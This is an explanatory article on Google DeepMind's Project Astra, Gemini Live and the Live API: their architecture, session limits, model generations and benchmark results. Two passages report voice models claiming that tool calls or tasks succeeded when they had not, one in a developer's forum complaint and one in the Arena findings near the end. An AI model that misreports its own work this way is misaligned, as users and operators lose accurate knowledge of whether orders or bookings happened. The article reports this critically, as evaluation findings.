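# Project Astra and Gemini Live: Google DeepMind's work on a universal assistant

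## What Google means by a universal assistant, and what it has released

Project Astra is a research prototype of an AI assistant that watches through a camera, listens, talks, and can recall what it saw and heard a little earlier. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built it on Gemini, the family of AI models behind Google's Gemini chatbot app. Google first showed Astra on 14 May 2024 at Google I/O, its yearly developer conference, and has never released it as a product. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models are unrelated. The public can instead use Gemini Live, a mode of the Gemini app in which a person talks with the assistant aloud and can share the phone's camera or screen with it.

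Google presents Project Astra and Gemini Live as steps towards a "universal AI assistant". How close Google is to building one depends a good deal on what the phrase means, which has changed slightly since the first demonstration.

### The 2024 demonstration

In the video Google played at the conference, a person walks through an office filming with a phone. The person shows the assistant a container of crayons and asks for a "creative alliteration". The news site Quartz reported that the answer began "Creative crayons color cheerfully". *Google unveils Project Astra chatbot tech and brings ‘AI overview’ to search* (Jones, 2024) quotes two more questions: "What neighborhood am I in?" and "Did you see where I left my glasses?"

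The question about the glasses is harder than the others because they are out of view by then, so the assistant can answer only from video it took in earlier. It correctly says they are on a desk, near a red apple. The person then puts on the glasses, a prototype with its own camera, and continues the conversation without the phone. Looking at a diagram of a computer system on a whiteboard, the wearer asks how to make the system faster, and the assistant suggests adding a cache (a store of recently used data) between the server and the database.

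The demonstration was prerecorded, as Gizmodo's *The Ultimate AI Agent in Project Astra* reported. Google DeepMind states on its *Project Astra* web page that the video consists of two continuous takes in real time, one on a Google Pixel phone and one on the prototype glasses. Google had reason to specify this because five months earlier it had conceded that a widely watched Gemini video, which seemed to show a fluent spoken exchange, was made from still images and typed prompts. A continuous take rules out that sort of editing, including the removal of awkward pauses. It does not show how many takes Google recorded before it got one it liked, or how well the assistant would have worked in an office that its makers had not chosen.

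On the same day, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, wrote that the company had "always wanted to develop universal AI agents" for everyday life (Hassabis, 2024, *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents*). He explained that Astra was short for "advanced seeing and talking responsive agent". He thought such an agent had to take in and remember what it sees and hears, be "proactive, teachable and personal", and respond quickly enough that talking to it feels natural. He singled out response time as a difficult engineering problem, and promised that some of these capabilities would reach the Gemini app later in 2024.

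### The definition

A year later, Google was using the word "assistant" instead of "agent". In *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant*, published by Google in May 2025, Hassabis defined it as an AI that is intelligent, understands the user's context, and "can plan and take action on your behalf, across any device". "Intelligent" adds little here, which leaves three conditions: understanding context, planning and acting for the user, and working across devices.

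Understanding context means the assistant has access to information about where the user is, what is in front of them, and what they are trying to do. Without this, it could not answer a question like "What is this part for?" Planning and acting means the assistant breaks a goal into steps and carries them out, whereas an ordinary chatbot would explain the steps and leave the user to do them. Working on any device means the same assistant is available on the phone, the computer and the glasses.

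Google illustrated the definition with a new Astra video about a man repairing a mountain bike. The assistant looks up how to fix the brakes and, on request, opens YouTube and plays a suitable video. It then searches the man's old emails for the bike's specifications and phones a local shop about a replacement part, according to Engadget's *Project Astra, Google's vision for a universal AI assistant*. The technology site Android Authority noted at the time that no assistant on the market could do all of that without some manual help, though Google already had separate features that would make it possible if chained together. Engadget found no clear release date.

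The definition doesn't specify how much context or action is enough. A product that reads one photograph has some context, and one that sets a timer has acted for the user, so almost any modern assistant meets the definition if it is read generously. The bicycle video is probably a better guide to what Hassabis has in mind. The definition also omits memory and proactivity (speaking or acting without being asked at that moment), which he had asked for in 2024, although he returns to both elsewhere in the post.

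He ties the project to a research aim of turning Gemini into a "world model", a system that can make plans and imagine new experiences by simulating parts of the world, as he says the brain does. He calls this a critical step towards the universal assistant but doesn't spell out why. Presumably, the reason is that planning means choosing between actions by their likely results, and an assistant that can't try every action for real has to predict those results instead. It should do so before it spends its user's money, for instance. A model trained only on text about brakes may be able to state that pads wear out, but one that can simulate the brake could also predict what will happen if the user loosens one bolt before another.

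Hassabis cites several systems as evidence of progress: DeepMind's earlier programs for Go and StarCraft; Genie 2, which generates an explorable 3D environment from a single image; the video generator Veo, for its grasp of everyday physics; and Gemini Robotics, which controls robots. These are different systems, and it is hard to say how much of their abilities carries over to an assistant on a phone.

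It is also unclear how much simulation ordinary errands need. Everything the assistant did in the bicycle video happened in software or over the phone. A browser or an email search returns the result of each action immediately, so a model can get quite far by acting, reading the result and acting again. The argument for a world model seems stronger for tasks that involve guiding a person's hands or moving a robot's than for what Hassabis calls "mundane admin".

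### A concept car and its production models

Google uses several similar names for quite different things. Greg Wayne, a research director at Google DeepMind, called Astra "kind of the concept car of a universal AI assistant", as Pierce reported in *Google's 'universal AI assistant' prototype can now do stuff for you* (2025). Carmakers build concept cars to try out ideas in public rather than to sell, and some of those ideas later appear in cars that people can buy. Pierce wrote that whatever works in Astra similarly moves on to Gemini and other apps.

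A later version of Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* page describes a prototype still limited to a small number of "trusted testers", with a waiting list. The prototype runs on Android phones and prototype glasses, and can carry one conversation from the phone to the glasses. Google DeepMind has also worked with Aira, a company whose human interpreters describe a caller's surroundings, to develop a version for blind and low-vision people. A professional oversees testers' sessions with that version live.

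Gemini Live is the released product. It runs on a Live model, a version of Gemini built for real-time conversation, and Google uses the same model in several products. Google's *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions* announced better speech from one such model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, in Gemini Live, the voice mode of Google Search and the company's developer tools. Outside developers can use the Live models through an interface called the Live API to build real-time conversation into their own products, such as a customer-service line.

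*Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) announced the newest of these models on 2 December 2026, with a companion model for live translation. Gemini 4 Live succeeds Gemini 3.8 Live, from September, and its main improvement is that it replies much faster. According to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* (McNeal, 2026), it went straight into the Gemini app, Search, the Live API and the software for Samsung's new glasses. But some new features, including "proactive video" and copying a particular voice, are for developers, so announcements about Live models are a poor guide to what users will find in the Gemini app.

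### From the prototype to the phone

Google partly kept its 2024 promise. It released Gemini Live in August of that year with voice only. Subscribers to Gemini Advanced, which cost about $20 a month in the United States, got it first, in English and on Android phones. Google opened it to free users on Android that autumn and to iPhone owners in November, but it still lacked the camera feature that had been central to the demonstration.

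Camera sharing arrived in March 2025, together with screen sharing, and again went first to paying subscribers on Android. On 7 April Google extended both to everyone with the Gemini app on a phone in its Pixel 9 or Samsung's Galaxy S25 line. Sheth (2025), in *5 ways to use Gemini Live with camera and screen sharing*, suggested pointing the camera at a cluttered cupboard or a squeaky chair and discussing the problem. Users could talk to Gemini Live in more than 45 languages. They had to be adults in a supported country, and company and school accounts did not yet qualify.

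On 20 May, at I/O 2025, Google dropped the charge altogether and began bringing the feature to iPhones, according to Android Authority's *Gemini Live camera and screen sharing kicks into high gear* (2025). The main ability shown in the 2024 video, talking with an assistant about whatever the camera shows, became free on ordinary phones almost exactly a year later, which is fast for a research demonstration.

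Search Live, a later product, works inside Google Search roughly as Gemini Live does in the Gemini app. Users ask questions aloud, with the camera on if they like, and hear answers that draw on the web. In March 2026 Google extended Search Live, free of charge, to more than 200 countries and territories. *Gemini Live is Google Home's next upgrade project* (Diaz, 2026) reported on 18 November 2026 that Google was also preparing Gemini Live for Google Home, its system for speakers, lights and other household devices, and that only subscribers would get it.

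These products meet Hassabis's definition best on context, but only partly. Gemini Live can discuss what the camera or screen shows for as long as the user shares it, and Search Live can do the same with the camera. But the user has to start the session and aim the phone, so both products are still some way short of an assistant that already has the context of what its user is doing.

The released products are weaker at acting on the user's behalf than at seeing. At the May 2025 launch Google said that Gemini Live would link to Maps, Calendar, the note-taking app Keep and the to-do list Tasks within weeks. Adding an event to a calendar is a single action, whereas the bicycle repair took a chain of them. Search Live mostly answers questions. Google was developing longer chains of action in Project Mariner, a separate prototype that operates a web browser. By May 2025 Mariner could run up to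 ten tasks at a time, including bookings and purchases. Google offered it to American subscribers of AI Ultra, its most expensive plan, while the universal assistant's ability to see was available to the public for free. Google (2025) announced at the same conference that developers would get Mariner's ability to control a computer.

Gemini Live runs on Android phones and iPhones, which nearly all phone owners use, and the Live API lets other companies build a Live model into almost any product. The API spreads the technology more than the assistant. For example, a shop's phone line that runs on Gemini 4 Live has no access to a caller's earlier conversations with Gemini.

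### Glasses

Glasses were part of the plan from the start. Hassabis told the audience in 2024 that it was easy to imagine having an expert assistant at your side "through your phone, or new exciting form factors like glasses", and the second half of the video was filmed through the prototype pair. A phone's camera captures only what the user points it at, whereas glasses face wherever the wearer looks and leave both hands free.

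The glasses took two and a half years and arrive in a reduced form. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 Google was planning both glasses without a screen and "display AI glasses", which show the wearer directions or translated captions inside the lens. At I/O on 19 May 2026, Izadi (2026) confirmed in *Intelligent eyewear is coming this fall* that the version without a screen, which answers by voice through speakers in the frame, would come first. Google leads on the software, Samsung worked on the electronics, and the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster designed the frames.

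Google opened orders for the glasses on 12 November, as announced in *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair* (Izadi, 2026). *You can finally pre-order Samsung's smart glasses with Android XR* (Mehta, 2026) lists starting prices of $395 for Warby Parker frames and $449 for Gentle Monster, a weight of about 41 grams and a claimed battery life of nine hours. The glasses go on sale on 10 December 2026. As of 5 December, what is known about using them comes from Google's own descriptions and short supervised trials.

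*I tested Google's $395 Intelligent Eyewear smart glasses* (Brown, 2026) describes one of those trials, a 30-minute session with final retail units. Brown held up an object and asked, "Hey Gemini, what is this thing?" Gemini replied that it did not know what he was looking at. Google's staff explained that he had to tell it to look, because it uses the camera only on an explicit instruction, to protect privacy. With the right wording, the feature works much as it does on a phone. But the best moment of the 2024 video would probably fail on the glasses Google is about to sell, because when someone asks where they left their keys, probably nobody had told Gemini to look at the time they put them down.

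The glasses come closer to the definition in their ability to act. Brown describes asking Gemini to text his wife that he is running late, or to dim the living-room lights, without explaining who she is or how the house is wired. Izadi went further in May, describing Gemini putting together a coffee order on the delivery service DoorDash in the background, with the phone still in the wearer's pocket, before the wearer confirms it. That is planning and acting in Hassabis's sense, though on a small scale.

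The glasses fall furthest short on "any device." They depend on a phone, and Mehta's list of compatible ones covers the Pixel 7 and later, the iPhone 13 Pro and later, and Samsung's Galaxy S and folding models with its latest software. All other Android phones, including expensive ones, are excluded at launch. Both brands go on sale in the United States, but only Gentle Monster does in South Korea. Thesis9's *Can You Buy Samsung and Google’s Gemini Smart Glasses in the UK?* (2026) warned British readers that importing a pair does not help, because the glasses work only with American and South Korean Google accounts.

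## How a live conversation works

Suppose someone points a phone at the pressure gauge of a hissing boiler and asks in a worried voice, "Is that too high?" No one could answer without seeing the gauge, and a good answer would also take account of the hiss and the worried tone. The system's design determines how much of this reaches the model and how soon the reply begins.

### Three programs in a row

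The older design, a cascaded pipeline, runs three programs in sequence. A speech recogniser turns the recording into text. A language model takes the text, and a camera image if the model accepts images, and generates a written answer. A speech synthesiser converts the answer into speech.

Each program adds delay, and the system also has to decide that the speaker has finished before the language model can answer. If it waits through 0.8 seconds of silence and the three programs then take 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3 seconds (invented but plausible figures), the person at the boiler hears nothing for two seconds. Engineers can shorten this by overlapping the stages, so that the synthesiser starts on the first sentence while the model is still writing the second. Even so, Google Cloud, the company's rented computing business, blamed this "high-latency pipeline" for awkward turn-taking when it announced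 the general release of the Live API.

Tone of voice is lost at the first step. The recogniser produces "is that too high" whether the speaker is frightened or idly curious. It also drops the stress on "that", which might mean the speaker is comparing two gauges, and the hiss, because it isn't a word. The language model can't recover any of this from the transcript. Similarly, the synthesiser receives the words of the answer with little or no indication of how to say them.

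### One model for listening and speaking

A native-audio model takes in the sound itself and generates speech directly. The app keeps a connection to Google's servers open and sends sound in small pieces while the person is still talking. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* specifies 16-bit sound at 16,000 samples a second (16 kHz) for input and 24 kHz for output. A recording can carry frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so the model receives sound up to 8 kHz, which is ample for speech, and the voice the user hears is slightly fuller. Developers can send audio at other rates, and the Live API converts it.

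The system turns the sound into tokens, the units of data a language model processes, at 25 a second. Each token therefore covers 40 milliseconds, short enough that a hesitation or a rise in pitch can show up in the tokens. The model produces its answer as speech, and the server returns it in chunks, so the phone can play the first chunk while the model is still generating the rest.

With no transcript in the middle, the worry and the hiss can both reach the model, though it may not use them. Developers have to switch on a separate Live API setting, "affective dialog", to let the model adapt its style to the user's tone. Native audio removes only some of the delay in the boiler example, because the system still has to work out when the person has stopped talking.

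### One frame a second

The app sends the camera's images as separate JPEG or PNG files, at most one a second, so the model receives a series of stills along with continuous audio. That is enough for the gauge, whose needle looks much the same from one second to the next.

The frame rate is too low for the boiler's warning light. Many appliances signal a fault by blinking in a pattern, and a light that blinks exactly twice a second is at the same point in its cycle whenever a frame arrives, so it would look permanently on or permanently off to the model. A screw dropped from a metre up can also fall to the floor between two frames, since it takes under half a second. The model would get one image of a hand holding a screw and another of an empty hand, and would have to guess what happened in between, perhaps with help from the sound of the screw landing. Quick gestures, sign language and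 most sports present the same difficulty.

The newest frame can also be up to a second old, so someone who moves the phone and immediately asks "What's this?" may get an answer about what the camera was pointing at before.

Recorded video does not have this limit. Google's *Gemini API I/O updates*, from May 2025, announced that developers could have the model sample an uploaded video at 60 frames a second where speed matters, as in games or sports. Live video gets far fewer frames, probably because each one costs money and takes up space in the model's context window.

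### Whose turn it is

The Live API determines when to answer mainly by detecting silence. Voice activity detection marks where speech starts and stops, and by default it treats the user's turn as over after about 800 milliseconds of silence. Google recommends a setting between 500 and 800. At 100 or 200 milliseconds, an ordinary pause for breath splits one question into fragments, and the model answers worse because it receives the pieces separately. A wait of two seconds or more makes the assistant seem slow.

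No single setting for a detector that measures silence suits everyone. If someone says "Is that too high, or..." and pauses for a second to think, the detector treats the question as finished, although a human listener would know from the grammar and intonation that more was coming.

McNeal reports Google's figure of 0.39 seconds to first audio for Gemini 4 Live. That is less than half the default wait, so the figure must either exclude the wait or be based on a much shorter one.

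Developers can reduce the delay by running a second detector on the phone. When it detects that the user has stopped speaking, it signals the server to answer at once, with the server's own silence timer as a backup. But if the phone's detector responds to pauses too quickly, it will cut people off mid-sentence. Developers can also switch off the server's detection. The app then has to supply the short stretch of sound from just before the detected start of speech, which the server otherwise adds to avoid clipping the first syllable.

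If the user starts speaking during an answer, the server cancels the rest, discards anything it has not yet sent, and notifies the app, which should stop playback and clear any audio waiting in its queue. The conversation history keeps only the part of the answer that the server had already sent.

A server can send speech faster than a phone plays it, which is why there is a queue to clear. The history may therefore contain a sentence that the server sent but the user never heard, and the model could later refer to it as though it had been said aloud.

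The server also cancels any unfinished requests to outside software and gives the app a list of them. Cancelling a request won't undo an order the app has already placed or a message it has already sent, so the developer has to plan for that.

This kind of detector can mistake a cough, a television or an encouraging "mm-hm" for an interruption. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* lists more reliable interruption in noisy places among the improvements in the 2.5 model but gives no measurement.

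The Live models use a full-duplex connection, meaning that sound can travel both ways at once. The server keeps monitoring the microphone while the assistant talks, so the user can interrupt. But the conversation normally still goes by turns. In the Live API's standard arrangement, the model waits for the user's turn to end before answering, and an interruption stops the answer rather than altering it. In a strictly full-duplex conversation, the model could murmur agreement while the user was speaking, or hear a correction such as "the other valve" and change its answer mid-sentence.

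Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* contrasts that model with "turn by turn systems" that wait for the speaker to finish. Deciding when to speak is easier for a translation model than for a conversational assistant, though, because the translation model should always be translating, while the assistant has to judge whether it is a good moment to speak at all.

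### How much fits in the context window

Everything the model can use while answering has to fit into its context window. That includes the sound and images so far, the model's own replies, and the developer's instructions. Google Cloud's *Start and manage live sessions* lists 25 tokens per second of sound and 258 per second of video, or 258 per frame at one frame a second. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview* gives an input limit of 131,072 tokens (128K).

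With the camera on, each second uses 283 tokens, 258 for images and 25 for sound. Images account for 91% of those tokens. At that rate, the 131,072-token window fills in about 7 minutes 43 seconds. The real figure is somewhat lower because the replies and instructions also take up room. With sound alone, the same window would last about 87 minutes.

The live camera can't simply run faster, because sixty frames a second at 258 tokens each would fill the context window in less than nine seconds.

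The documented session limits are much shorter than these sums imply. Google's *Session management with Live API* lists limits, without compression, of 15 minutes for sound alone and 2 minutes for sound with video. Google Cloud attributes these to "token limits", but two minutes of sound and video use only about 34,000 tokens, roughly a quarter of the context window.

The two-minute cap fits an older, smaller context window. A September 2025 preview of the 2.5 native-audio model had a default window of 32,768 tokens, which developers could enlarge to 128K. At 283 tokens a second, the default window fills in 116 seconds. Google probably set the caps for the small window and then kept them. The 15-minute cap fits less well because that much incoming sound takes only 22,500 tokens, although the assistant's own speech could take up much of the remainder.

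Apps can also save space by sending fewer images. Starting with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the default is to count every video frame as part of the user's turn, including frames from when nobody was speaking. To save money, Google suggests that developers send frames only while there is sound activity. An app that follows this advice has no images from the silences, so if the user put down a pair of glasses without speaking, the assistant would have no record of where.

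### Longer conversations, and what they lose

Developers get past the time limits by turning on compression. When the conversation reaches a set number of tokens, the server discards the oldest turns or replaces them with a summary. Without compression, a conversation that exceeds the context window may slow down, produce invented answers or end abruptly.

By default, compression begins when the context window is 80% full and cuts its contents in half, according to *Manage sessions for the Live API*, part of the documentation for Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. With the camera on continuously, the first cut would come after just over six minutes and leave the most recent three. The next cut would come three minutes later.

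The detailed record covers a varying span of about three to six minutes. Someone who asks about an object seen five minutes ago may or may not get a correct answer, depending on when the server last compressed the conversation. A summary helps only if it mentions the object. For example, "The user was checking a boiler" is a fair summary of several minutes of video, but it omits the glasses on the shelf beside the boiler.

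Developers can set both the number of tokens that triggers compression and the number kept afterward. Keeping fewer tokens leaves more room for new material, but the model loses older turns sooner. The server has to compress far more often if it keeps nearly everything. Google Cloud's sample code uses extreme settings, triggering compression at 10,000 tokens and keeping 512, less than two seconds of sound and video. An assistant in a camera app with those settings would have almost no memory of the conversation in progress (session memory). Compression does not remove the developer's instructions.

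Each connection is also limited to about ten minutes, regardless of how much the context window holds. The server sends a warning a minute before the limit, and the app can then open a new connection and send a code, called a handle, to restore the conversation. The same method works when a phone loses its connection while switching from Wi-Fi to the mobile network. This feature, called session resumption, is off unless the developer enables it.

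Resumption handles last for 2 hours through Google's ordinary developer service and 24 hours through Google Cloud. The Google Cloud documentation also gives a window of around ten minutes for reconnecting, so relying on the full 24 hours is risky. Resumption restores only the context that the server saved, so it can't recover turns that compression has already removed, and it may miss the last moments before a connection failed. An optional mode reports the last message included in the saved context, so that the app can resend any later ones.

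### Tools that run during the conversation

The person at the boiler might now ask what pressure the manufacturer recommends. The model can look this up by function calling, which means sending a structured request to outside software such as a search engine or a calendar. The app or Google's server carries out the request and returns the result.

In the simple version of function calling, the model is silent until the result arrives. That is tolerable for a calendar entry but uncomfortable for a slow search, because silence on a phone or through earphones soon feels like a fault. In background function calling, the conversation continues while the function runs. The user can add a detail, such as that the boiler is ten years old, and the assistant can respond.

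When a background call returns a result, developers can have Gemini 3.8 Live interrupt what it is saying to mention it, wait until the conversation is idle, or take it in silently for later use. Pydantic, which makes software tools for developers, warns that on Gemini's Live models, a background call to a tool that returns quickly can cut off a sentence that has barely begun and leave an empty turn in the history. It recommends background calls for slow tools.

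### Five generations of Live models

Google opened the first version of the Live API to developers in December 2024, with Gemini 2.0. Google Cloud's *Live API* documentation for Gemini 2.0 Flash Live already specifies the sound formats in use today. The design, which developers call a half-cascade, was a compromise between the two described above. The model took in sound directly but wrote its answer as text, which a synthesiser read aloud. Worry in the user's voice could therefore reach the model, but the model had little control over how its answer sounded.

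Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio generated the speech as well. Google made it generally available in December 2025 and plans to withdraw it on 13 December 2026. It offered 30 voices in 24 languages, could switch languages during a conversation, and introduced the setting for responding to emotion.

Some developers thought the move to native audio was a step backwards. In *Bring back the Half Cascade gemini-live-2.5-flash-preview model*, forum user BarricadeBandit wrote that the older half-cascade version had called tools correctly "90-100% of the time", whereas the native-audio model often failed and then replied that the call had been made. This is one person's estimate, not a test result, but the older design does have a real attraction in that text is easier to inspect. The native-audio models in the Live API reply only in sound, so an app that needs text has to ask for a transcript.

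Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, from March 2026, builds on Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026). It also changed how developers control the model's "thinking", the intermediate reasoning it generates before answering. Thinking helps with hard questions but takes time, and a delay of a few seconds that hardly matters in a typed chat is a noticeable silence in speech. Developers could set a "thinking budget" for the 2.5 model, while for 3.1 they chose among four levels, from minimal (the default) to high. The 3.1 model lacked the emotion setting and background function calling that Google had offered in earlier versions of the Live API.

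In September 2026 Google introduced two models for natural conversation, described in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026). The standard version interleaves reasoning with speech, has no adjustable reasoning level, and runs tools in the background unless the developer chooses otherwise. Google recommends it for most uses.

The Extended Thinking version has three levels and keeps reasoning in the background while it speaks. It runs tools only in the background, so it might say that it is checking the boiler's specifications, chat for a moment, and give the answer once it has one. In the older models, the signal that a turn was complete meant that the model had finished its work. Extended Thinking can send that signal while it is still working, so apps have to check a separate status message before they treat the assistant as idle.

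Gemini 4 Live, which Li and Crew announced in December, restores adjustable thinking to the main model. AlternativeTo's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live with faster voice, translation, and visual capabilities* (2026) connects this feature with complex reasoning. A developer can therefore choose faster replies for small talk and deeper thinking for a difficult fault without changing models. In Search Live, the model can also generate visuals to accompany the spoken answer.

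TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live*, a summary of Google's technical description, reports that despite its name, the model builds mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, the basis of 3.1 Flash Live, with some abilities from a newer model called Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Google has changed how quickly the Live models answer and what they can do while talking, but their context window has been 128,000 tokens since the 2.5 generation. If images still use as many tokens as they did in 3.8 Live, an uncompressed conversation with the camera on fills the window in under eight minutes.

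## How well the models converse and complete tasks

Google promotes its Live models for natural conversation, which requires several abilities. For example, someone might phone a restaurant's voice assistant to book a table for six on Friday, switch to Saturday, and ask whether the set menu would be cheaper than ordering separately. The assistant has to compare the prices, remember the right day, enter the booking in the restaurant's system, and avoid long silences. Researchers mostly test these abilities separately, and a model that is excellent at one can be poor at another.

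### Reasoning, and the time it takes

Big Bench Audio tests reasoning about spoken questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, adapted it from a set of written puzzles. The company's *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes 1,000 recordings in 23 synthetic voices, 250 for each of four question types. In one type, the model hears an argument about who is friends with whom and decides whether the conclusion follows. The others involve counting objects, determining whether a series of steps leads back to the start, and working out who is telling the truth.

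Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 95.9% with thinking set to high and 70.5% at minimal, the default, on a test run by Artificial Analysis. Google DeepMind published both scores in the model card, a short document on how the company built and tested the model. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found that the model took 2.98 seconds to start speaking at high thinking and 0.96 seconds at minimal.

The high setting adds two seconds of silence before each answer and reduces the errors from 295 in 1,000 to 41. The score at the minimal setting is also weaker than it looks, because guessing would get about 375 questions right. Three of the four question types have only two possible answers.

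A two-second delay is worthwhile when a user asks whether two medicines together exceed the daily limit, but not when they ask the name of a flower. The developer generally has to choose the setting before knowing what the user will ask.

OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 originally had much the same problem. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* gives response times from 1.12 seconds at minimal effort to 2.33 at high. By early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed GPT-Realtime-2 at 1.14 seconds on high, almost the same as on minimal. On high, Gemini 4 Live scored 98.3% and took 0.39 seconds, compared with 1.18 for Gemini 3.8 Live, which fits Google's claim of a more than threefold improvement. StepAudio 3 Realtime scored 99.7% but took 8.83 seconds, too long for a conversation.

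Time to first sound is an imperfect measure of how long people wait for an answer, because a model can start with "let me check that" and still need several seconds to give the answer. The Live API's silence timer can also add to the wait.

The model card seems to describe a different test under the name Big Bench Audio. Google DeepMind writes that the test pairs clips of speech or natural sounds with written questions, and covers skills such as recognising sounds and identifying accents. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), a companion document, repeats this. But the scores come from Artificial Analysis, the company that made Big Bench Audio, and its test consists of spoken logic puzzles. Readers of the card could mistake the 95.9% score for evidence that the model can recognise natural sounds, which Big Bench Audio doesn't test.

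Scores on Big Bench Audio are also nearing the maximum. When Artificial Analysis introduced the test, *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio*, on Hugging Face, reported that GPT-4o scored 92% on a written version but only 66% when it listened and spoke. Several speech models now score above 98%, so differences between the top models mean little.

### Long and untidy conversations

Audio MultiChallenge, a benchmark from the AI data company Scale AI, uses 452 conversations to test how well models handle the way people talk. The model has to follow instructions throughout, stay consistent with its earlier answers, use details the speaker mentioned several turns ago, and handle spoken corrections such as "Friday, no, sorry, Saturday".

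In Scale AI's tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 36.1% at high thinking and 26.8% at minimal, up from 21.5% and 13.9% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio. The improvement is large, but the model still failed nearly two-thirds of the time even at high thinking. These tests are much closer to ordinary conversation than the logic puzzles in Big Bench Audio, and more thinking helped less on them, adding 9 points compared with 25 on the puzzles.

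The 36.1% score was the highest of the seven in Google DeepMind's chart, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 at 34.7%. If each of the 452 conversations counts as one pass or fail, the score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the 1.4-point lead could easily be due to chance.

Full Duplex Bench tests how well a model handles the timing of a conversation, including whether it waits through a pause, takes its turn, stops when interrupted, and carries on when the listener only murmurs "mm-hmm". Google has made its clearest progress in this area. On the part of the test that Artificial Analysis uses, the September 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio scored 30.3% and the December preview scored 44.0%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 74.3% with thinking set to high, and Gemini 3.8 Live scored 96.1%.

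EchoChain, another benchmark, tests how a model responds after being interrupted. Suppose the restaurant's assistant is reading out Friday's free tables when the caller cuts in with "Saturday, actually". The assistant might stop, then carry on with Friday's tables. It might also switch to Saturday but forget that the booking is for six, or answer the correction and never return to the booking. A test that measures only whether the assistant stopped talking would miss all three mistakes.

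### Completing a task

Results for completing tasks vary widely from one test to another. ComplexFuncBench tests whether a model can make a series of function calls for travel bookings, in which later calls depend on earlier results. Google converted the benchmark's written prompts to synthetic speech, ran the test itself, and reported a score of 90.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with thinking set to high, up from 71.5% for the previous model.

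The same model at the same setting scored 37.7% on τ-Voice, a test in which a simulated customer calls about an airline booking, a shop order or a phone service, and the model has to resolve the whole request. BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* reports 278 tasks and describes calls with accents, background noise and dropped audio.

Part of the gap probably arises because the two benchmarks define success differently. Google reports ComplexFuncBench as function-calling accuracy, while τ-Voice gives credit only for completed tasks. If a model gets each step right 90.8% of the time and its errors are independent, it would finish a ten-step task only 38% of the time. That figure is close to 37.7% by coincidence, since tasks differ in length, but small error rates do compound over many steps.

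Mistakes also have different consequences in the two tests. Google describes ComplexFuncBench as having a "static context", which presumably means that the earlier conversation stays the same whatever the model does. In τ-Voice, what the model says affects the rest of the conversation. If the model mishears a booking reference, it has to notice and ask again, or everything after that goes wrong.

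The test behind Google's 90.8% also uses synthesised speech, which lacks the hesitations, restarts and "ums" of real requests. Full-Duplex-Bench-v3 tests tool use too, but with recordings of real people. Google's score therefore measures how well the model calls tools after a clear request, and τ-Voice is a better guide to how it would perform for a customer on a bad line.

BestHub also reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio had the shortest τ-Voice calls, averaging 2.4 minutes. However, the model's December preview completed only 22.8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's results. Some of those calls were probably short because the model abandoned the task or wrongly treated it as finished.

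Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking raised Google's τ-Voice score to 68.6%, but it scored only 35.1% on a banking version of the test, so the improvement doesn't carry over fully to every kind of business. The standard Gemini 3.8 Live scored 30.1% on the main test, lower than 3.1 Flash Live with thinking set to high.

### What callers like

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) describes a test with paid human participants, who, unlike simulated customers, can report which conversation they preferred. Each participant holds separate live conversations with two anonymous models and votes for one. Fifteen of the scenarios need tools, such as ordering a takeaway, and twenty don't, such as asking about opening hours. Artificial Analysis converts the votes into scores using Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. For the scenarios with tools, it also checks whether the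 model's final tool call was correct.

In August 2026, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, set to minimal thinking, was the best-liked model, with an Elo score of 1,046, but it completed only 74.6% of its tasks. SpaceXAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 scored 908 and completed 94.7%. By the usual Elo formula, the 138-point gap means people would choose Gemini over Grok about 69% of the time, even though Gemini failed tasks nearly five times as often.

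One explanation is that callers don't always know a task has failed. Someone who is told their dentist appointment is booked has no reason to mark the assistant down until they learn that it isn't. Artificial Analysis found conversations in which the model sounded as though it had done what was asked, even though the final tool call had not succeeded. The developer quoted earlier had the same complaint about Gemini 2.5.

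The slower, high-thinking setting made no visible difference to 3.1 Flash Live's success on these errands, such as ordering a takeaway. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* reports a success rate of 71.8% at high thinking. The 95% confidence interval is 66.4% to 76.7%, which overlaps heavily with the interval for minimal thinking, 69.4% to 79.2%.

### Google's models and their rivals

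These figures from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in early December 2026 directly compare Google's recent models with three competitors. "Success" and "Preference" come from the Arena.

| Model | Big Bench Audio | Full Duplex Bench | τ-Voice | Success | Preference (Elo) | First sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 71.3% | 72.3% | 26.2% | 74.1% | 1,078 | 0.96 s |
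| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 96.6% | 74.3% | 37.7% | 73.1% | 1,063 | 2.99 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 91.7% | 96.1% | 30.1% | 94.6% | 1,063 | 1.18 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, high | 97.7% | 91.9% | 68.6% | 86.0% | 927 | 1.35 s |
| Gemini 4 Live, high | 98.3% | 94.5% | 75.0% | 90.8% | 949 | 0.39 s |
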